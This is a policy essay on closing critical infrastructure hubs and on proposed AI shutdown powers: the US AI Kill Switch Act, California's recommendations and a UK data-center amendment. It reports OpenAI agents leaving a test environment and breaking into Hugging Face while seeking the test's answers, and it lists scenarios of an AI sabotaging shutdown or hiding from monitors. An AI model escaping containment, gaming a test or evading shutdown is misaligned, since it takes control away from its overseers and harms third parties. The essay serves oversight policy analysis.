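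Real losses also don't accumulate at a steady rate. A hospital may manage for a few hours with paper records, and a business may survive a day offline but not a month, as some Iranian companies feared during their country's shutdowns.

### Ukraine in December 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers hit three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to NDTV. The attacks cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information.

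The attackers also tried to hinder the repairs. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes on industrial control systems, reports that they wiped workstations, corrupted communications devices, sabotaged backup power supplies and flooded call centers with fake calls.

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews traveled to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and the power came back within one to six hours. Staff also switched the dispatch control center from automatic to manual mode, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a summary from CCDCOE, a cyber defense center associated with NATO. They could restore service without first removing every trace of the intruders, because closing a breaker by hand doesn't require the control software.

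Manual fallback restored customers' electricity long before normal operation returned. The affected sites were still working under constraints more than two months later, and the companies needed months to recover their computer systems fully.

The Ukrainian companies could restore power by hand because their grid allowed manual override and they had crews who could reach the breakers. The task was also fairly simple, since closing one breaker can restore power to many customers. Running a whole country's grid by hand would be harder, because it would take people at far more sites and a reliable way for them to coordinate.

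According to SANS and E-ISAC, an update from one of the companies led to early reports that about 80,000 customers were affected, roughly a third of the eventual total. Officials comparing losses in the first hours of an emergency may have to rely on figures that are just as inaccurate.

### Colonial Pipeline in May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel through more than 5,500 miles of pipeline and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. On May 7, 2021, the company discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had locked its business computers and was demanding a ransom. Colonial stopped shipping fuel about an hour later, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021).

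An operations supervisor, not the hackers, shut down the pipeline. The supervisor was trying to keep the malware from reaching the network that controls the pipeline, "if it had not already," as chief executive Joseph Blount said in testimony quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The supervisor could not know how far the malware had spread and accepted a certain loss to avoid a possible accident, which was probably reasonable with an hour's information.

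The shutdown lasted five days. Senator Rob Portman said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) that drivers panic-bought fuel because they did not know how long the shortage would last, and that many service stations ran out. The harm from closing a hub therefore depends partly on how long people expect it to stay closed. A government that could credibly promise to reopen a hub by a specific date might prevent some of the hoarding.

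Blount said in written testimony that Colonial got some local lines running by hand within hours, with help from the security firm Mandiant. But he told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to run the system manually had been retiring. Executives decided it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart the computerized controls.

The ransom was about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoins. The pipeline carries more than 100 million gallons a day, so the ransom came to less than five cents per gallon of one day's shipments. An intruder who understood how much the East Coast needed the fuel could have asked for much more.

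Colonial also had a harder job than the Ukrainian crews. Its staff had to coordinate equipment along a very long line, and starting one section helped little unless the sections on either side could handle the fuel. Even a company with many experienced workers might have struggled to restart the whole line by hand.

### How far operators depend on AI

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper the Carnegie Endowment published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to gradually displace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course.

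They also point out that AI itself depends on electricity, water, data centers and telecommunications. This could make a closed hub harder to reopen. For example, a blackout could cut power to the data center running the AI that a power company relies on to help restore the grid.

How much losing the AI matters depends on what it does. OpenMined describes uses ranging from analytics dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. A control room can keep working without a dashboard, but losing its load management software is much more serious if nobody on the shift has ever balanced the load without it. PJM, where people still make the real-time decisions, should cope better than an operator that has handed those decisions to software.

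Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper urges companies and governments to apply established resilience practices to AI now, before the changes become too expensive or impractical, and argues that the current AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost. In a separate column, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI, so that one failed component doesn't bring down the rest.

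The argument about timing is persuasive, because a company can keep its experienced staff more easily than it can replace them ten years later. The evidence that automation is already destroying manual skills is weaker. Blount's remark about retirements is believable, but he was only one executive, and he was explaining why his company had paid criminals.

Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, gives another example. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call back retired programmers to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. The systems used COBOL, an old programming language that few beginners still learned. The states were short of people who could maintain software, not people who could work without it, but the cause was similar, because people had stopped learning a skill that seemed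 obsolete while governments still depended on it.

Price worries that confident predictions about automation could end training for essential jobs too early and proposes keeping a reserve of trained workers. The states were lucky to have retirees to call on. If a company has run on software for 40 years, its retirees won't know how to run it by hand either.

Companies could also limit what they let AI do. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems struggle with cascading failures outside the conditions they were trained for. They propose four levels of human oversight, depending on how complex and risky a task is and how serious a failure would be. Newer models may cope better with a crisis, but that wouldn't help if the AI caused it. Even with oversight, an employee who approves an AI's decisions all year may be too out of practice to make them alone.

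### Limiting dependence in advance

Someone who thinks premise 5 is usually true could answer that governments and companies can reduce this dependence by holding drills, keeping spare capacity and planning to shut a facility down in stages.

Governments have started recommending some of this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) advised infrastructure companies on keeping services running in a crisis, and CISA launched an American version in May 2026. CISA tells companies to assume that outside connections will be unreliable and that intruders will already have some access to their control systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also wants those systems to survive extended isolation, SecurityWeek reports.

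In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners published more detailed guidance on isolating vital control systems. According to *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026), it recommends building dedicated isolation points so that a company can contain an attack and still deliver essential services. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water companies to prepare a plan for isolating systems in stages, test it periodically and keep a paper copy. It also advises finding and removing any dependence on office computers that would stop the control systems from working on their own.

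That last piece of advice might have helped Colonial. According to Portman, the company quickly disconnected its operational systems to protect them, which made its main pipelines unusable. If those systems could have run safely without the business network, the supervisor might not have had to choose between risking the spread of malware and stopping the fuel supply.

All of these preparations have drawbacks. A drill on paper is inexpensive but does not prove that anyone can do the work. A drill on live equipment is better evidence, but it takes experienced people away from their jobs and may cause an outage. Spare equipment sits idle in most years, and somebody has to keep its software up to date. Shutting down in stages gives customers time to adjust but also gives an unauthorized controller time to react.

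Suppose, in the original example, that spare equipment and drills cost $2 million a year and cut the time to restore service from 72 hours to 24. Closing the hub would then cost $48 million, $72 million less than waiting. On average, the preparations would save more than they cost if the chance of a takeover were above about 2.8 percent a year (2 ÷ 72). That is a high chance for any one facility, but the same equipment would also help after a fire or an ordinary software failure, which are much more common. The preparations could therefore be worthwhile even if nobody ever took over the hub.

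The company that runs the hub would pay the $2 million, while its customers would avoid most of the losses, so the company would probably prepare too little on its own. Governments can require preparations or help pay for them, but in September 2026 CISA was ending six free security assessments for infrastructure companies because of its workload (Geller 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). In November, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, urged Congress and the administration to make operational resilience a central aim of AI security policy.

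### Closing part of the example hub

The example hub's engineers could run much of the power system by hand if the breakers and generators have manual controls, but they can't route internet traffic that way. The nearest thing to a manual fallback for the exchange would be to run cables directly between its largest member networks, bypassing the switches. Smaller members would have to find other routes.

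Officials can treat the exchange and the data center as separate facilities. Suppose the numbers in the original example divide as follows, with 72 hours to restore either part and 240 hours until a replacement is ready.

| Part of the hub | Loss per hour of closure | Loss per hour of hostile control | Total loss from closing | Total loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | $0.5 million | $0.35 million | $36 million | $84 million |
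| Data center | $1.5 million | $0.15 million | $108 million | $36 million |

Closing only the exchange would cost $72 million in total, compared with $120 million for leaving the whole hub open and $144 million for closing all of it. The exchange is the cheaper part to close because most of its members can reroute their traffic.

This assumes that the AI does not respond. If it used the power software to threaten the tenants, and the expected loss at the data center rose above $0.45 million an hour, officials should close the data center too. They might therefore want engineers at the breakers before anyone disconnected the exchange.

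They could also make the data center cheaper to close. Suppose a hospital accounts for $1.1 million of the $1.5 million hourly loss from closure, and engineers need a day to get its records running safely elsewhere. Closing the data center after that would cost about $29 million, compared with $32 million for leaving it open for the remaining 216 hours, so moving that one tenant would be enough to change the decision.

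Officials could not collect these figures during an emergency. The company could ask its tenants beforehand how many hours each could manage without the data center, then have the hospital practice working without it for an afternoon to check its answer.

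## Shutdown powers proposed for AI

Most emergency powers over infrastructure predate fears of runaway AI. To use one against an AI, officials would have to treat the AI as something else, such as a threat of war or a danger to the electricity grid. In 2026, politicians in Washington, California and London proposed powers specifically for AI.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | British amendment |
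|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The homeland security secretary | The state | A senior minister |
| Who receives it | The largest AI companies | AI companies | Data center operators |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | An emergency | A security or operational failure involving AI that risks catastrophe |
| Required preparation | A working way to shut the AI down | Verified plans for containing a model | Shutdown equipment, secure communications and drills |

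### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu urged Congress to pass it in 2026. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

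Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have duties only if it met all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

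Probably only a few large developers and cloud companies would qualify. A startup could sell an equally capable model for months without qualifying, because it would have earned nothing from the model the year before. More computing would also fall below the threshold as prices fell. If a model needed $150 million of computing and cloud prices then dropped by 40 percent, the same computing would cost $90 million. To address this, the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

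The homeland security secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
2. The AI does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
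4. The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions at critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Only the second kind requires any damage, so officials could act on the first day of a takeover, while a hub still worked normally. But the last kind is very broad. A chatbot that flattered users when nobody wanted it to might technically be pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

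The secretary would act through the director of CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The President would not have to declare an emergency. The order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, or suspend a particular account. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would have to verify that the company had obeyed, by inspecting the site if necessary. That is an improvement on the Salt Typhoon case, in which telephone companies simply announced that their networks were secure. Outsiders might still learn little, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit.

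A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The company's model could therefore stay switched off for a week during reconsideration and much longer during the court case, unless the judges suspended the order.

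Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum as $20 million per violation, but the bill applies it to each day of disobedience. Twenty-five days would cost as much as the smallest covered company earns from its AI in a year. This penalty is a far stronger incentive to comply than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine, although the bill has no prison term. CISA would also have to offer a hearing before imposing the fine.

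The bill also does not count a failure to comply as a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI took ten days to shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, and it might have avoided a fine by blaming defects in its shutdown system. A company whose shutdown switch failed during an emergency could make the same argument. An exception for paperwork is reasonable, but this one would be safer if it did not apply to emergency orders.

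Orders would have no expiry date, unlike emergency orders to protect the American grid. The bill would neither compensate a company nor protect it from its customers' claims. These omissions give some support to the Cato Institute's worry that fear of AI could make emergency powers routine. A secretary who disliked a company could cite one minor incident to keep its product off the market indefinitely, and the company's main protection would be the court.

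### Whether the bill covers the incident behind it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Lawmakers cite the test as evidence that AI safety can't depend on voluntary promises, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing."

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that simulates real conditions, uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws, and takes place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents left the controlled environment when they reached the public internet, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

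OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the break-in was part of "other structured testing," which the bill does not define or require to take place in a controlled environment. The agents were looking for the test's answers, so in a sense they were still taking the test. But a court would probably reject this argument, because it would let a developer escape the law whenever something went wrong during a test, however far the damage spread.

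The break-in would therefore probably count as a covered incident, most likely as the pursuit of an unintended goal. The June 27 alert and the July 4–5 outage probably would not count, because both concerned OpenAI's own network during its own tests. Yet they were the best opportunities to stop the agents before they reached anyone outside OpenAI.

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The drafters therefore probably didn't know about the incident when they wrote the exclusion, which would explain why the exclusion suits it so badly. Congress could fix the exclusion by limiting it to events that stay inside the test environment.

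Even a clearer definition would not have brought the government in sooner, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its models were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on August 4. By then the shutdown was over and the White House had long since been briefed. The bill would let CISA demand testimony and documents without waiting for a report, but CISA would first need a reason to ask. Premise 1, that officials learn in time, remains the bill's weakest point.

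### Who would not receive an order

The bill would create a clear power over the largest AI companies, but it would not cover many of the people and businesses that might have to stop an AI.

| Who | Why the bill would not cover them |
|---|---|
| Smaller businesses that run or adapt powerful models | They earn less than $500 million from the model |
| People who run downloaded models | They usually offer the model to nobody, and the bill exempts purely personal, academic and noncommercial use |
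| Data centers that rent out space or machines | They do not operate the AI |
| Electricity companies and network carriers | They do not operate it either |

The medium-sized company in the Brown University scenario, whose hacking agent runs in rented space, would be in the first row. The developer of the model it uses might be large enough for the bill to cover, but an order to the developer would achieve nothing because the developer has no access to the adapted agent. The company that owns the building could stop the agent, but the bill would not give the secretary power to order it to.

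When CISA updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make their models' weights available, so it might extend the bill to developers of downloadable models. That would still not cover the copies people already have. A court would probably reject a rule that covered electricity companies, since the rest of the bill concerns businesses that operate AI.

The bill's narrow coverage has a decent justification. A small business would struggle to maintain an elaborate shutdown system, and the bill tells CISA to consider that cost. The largest developers also serve the most customers, so an order to one of them could stop many copies of a model at once. Moran expects AI to keep advancing and thinks it should, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. He describes the bill as a way to keep people in control of what they build.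 But once an AI has escaped from a large developer's computers, the bill would leave officials with much the same powers as before.

### California's recommendations

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement, Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful models able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies and outside experts to examine the idea again, but his order did not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

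California released its recommendations on November 18. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Any review would presumably have to come afterwards. Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down a dangerous model, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

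California's approach to premise 1 is better than the federal bill's. It would have independent testers examine models throughout training, development and deployment, so someone outside OpenAI might have seen the warnings that its staff misjudged in June and early July. The federal bill largely omits the stage when those warnings appeared. Independent testers could misjudge warnings too, but they would have less reason to want the test to continue.

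The recommendations also cover more companies, since the state's baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, whatever their revenue. If a developer could no longer control its AI, cutting it off would depend largely on who else received orders. The California proposal to involve power companies could help, and the state would have a better claim than the federal government to regulate them, because retail electricity is mostly a state matter. But a California order would be hard to enforce against a data center in another state, such as Virginia.

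The state consulted its Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems. Consulting the emergency office was sensible because it should know how to reach people at night and which hospitals can't lose power. It is less clear whether the state would have engineers who could check that a model had stopped.

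None of this has legal force without new legislation. Newsom is leaving office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Safety advocates also support the plan. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. According to Moses, the legislature could act sooner by a two-thirds vote, or the governor might use an executive order or emergency powers.

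Moses expects some version of the shutdown power to pass, but also expects opposition. AI companies tend to dislike giving a government the ability to shut down their models, and the Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, so a state shutdown order could end up in court before anyone knows whether it works. Newsom accuses President Trump of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. A federal executive order of June 2 only asked companies to join voluntary tests of their models' hacking abilities and to give the government up to 30 days of early access before wide release.

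### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding a power over data centers to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services. Eleven other members backed him, including two Conservatives. He worked on the amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, which says on its page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment might put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

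The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing a Secretary of State, a senior minister, to shut down a data center or an AI system in it. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer system, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The risk could be of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life, and the Secretary of State could act before any of these occurred.

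The amendment would require data centers used for AI to install any equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, maintain a secure channel for receiving it and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

These duties make premise 3 much more likely to hold, because the order would go to people with physical access to the equipment. The secure channel would also help if a hub's email passed through hijacked switches. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act already lets the government do nearly anything in a severe enough emergency, so these preparations may matter more than the power to give the order.

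However, the amendment covers an AI only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. This definition suits commercial products, but it excludes an agent that an intruder runs secretly on rented machines, because the agent is available to nobody else.

The enforcement powers are also oddly tied to the preparation rules. Officials could close a building or turn off its systems themselves if they believed the operator was breaking those rules or was about to. An operator that had installed every switch and held every drill, but refused to shut down, would not clearly have broken them. Ministers could probably fix this by adding a duty to obey when they wrote the regulations.

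If officials stepped in, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the measures and order compensation. The amendment gives no such explicit right against the shutdown order itself, although an operator might be able to challenge it through ordinary judicial review.

The House of Commons debated the amendment on June 16, 2026, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The government had resisted earlier AI amendments. In February a minister declined to add AI to the bill's incident-reporting rules, saying that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. He preferred to deal with AI risks mainly where people use the technology, with help from the government's AI Security Institute.

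That position is reasonable for incident reports but less convincing as an answer to Sobel, because existing rules do not require data centers to practice an emergency shutdown. His amendment would meet the minister's objection if it applied to any catastrophic failure, whatever its cause. This version would also be easier to use, since officials would not first have to establish that an AI was involved.

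Part 4 of the bill lets the government give directions in the interests of national security. A minister might be able to use such a direction to close a data center, but without the equipment and drills, carrying it out would again depend on improvisation.

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers, so the bill had evidently arrived there without Sobel's clause. He called the powers a "vital safety net," according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The UK Parliament reported that the Lords were still considering amendments in late August, including government changes to the national security directions.

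ITPro's headline refers to the criticism that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology. The criticism is fair, because closing a data center in London does not affect an AI running in Texas. Dependence also means Britain can lose access to the foreign models it uses. During the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could similarly cut off a British hospital that used an American model, without giving the hospital a say.

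### Who decides and how the machines stop

The Brown University paper criticizes policy proposals for neglecting how anyone would stop an AI, and this criticism largely applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill specifies which officials the secretary must consult and how many hours a company has to object, but leaves the switch itself to rules CISA would write later. It does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency or to make it work independently of the software it is meant to stop. CISA could, and probably should, include both requirements in its rules.

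The complaint applies much less to Sobel's amendment, which has more detail on equipment and exercises than on how the minister should decide. California's proposal falls in between, because it would require companies to have their containment plans verified.

Better switches also create a risk that the wrong person might use them. In the Commons debate, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. He feared that somebody could have disabled whole public transport networks. A remote switch that let a minister close every large data center in Britain would be a very attractive target for intruders. The secure channel in Sobel's amendment would therefore be safer if it carried an order to people on site who operated the equipment by hand, though that would take longer.

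All three proposals give least attention to premise 5, that the state can bear losing what it closes. The American bill addresses it most fully. It directs CISA to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the businesses that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These instructions are useful, although an earlier version may share the flaw that caused the emergency. The British amendment allows a shutdown to prevent large-scale disruption to essential services, but it does not require the minister to consider how many of those services the shutdown would disrupt.

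### The proposed powers at the example hub

Suppose the AI at the example hub is a software assistant that runs on a large developer's computers, and an engineer gave it too many permissions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could order the developer to suspend the account it uses. The AI would stop sending instructions to the switches and the power software, without anyone having to close the exchange or the data center. This is the most promising use of any of the three proposals, because the order would go to a company that still controlled its own machines, and the developer's other customers would lose nothing.

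Somebody would first have to identify the developer and the account involved. The hub's engineers could not trust their own logs, but the developer could search its records for an account sending commands to an internet exchange. The engineers would also have to replace the hub's software afterwards, in case the AI had left programs behind or opened a second account elsewhere.

If the developer could not find the account, the secretary could order the developer to shut down the whole model. That would stop the AI at the hub but also take the model away from every other customer. Some of those customers might be power companies or ports, where losing the model could cause further emergencies.

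If the AI was instead a downloaded model running on the hub's own servers, neither the federal bill nor an order from California to the model's developer would reach it. Under the British power, officials could at least send an order to the company that runs the data center, if they could show that somebody had made the AI "available" to anyone. That company would already want to stop the AI, so the order would add little compared with the equipment and drills. If the company had installed a switch that worked without the power software, and its engineers had practiced using it, they might be able to turn off the servers within minutes of deciding to.
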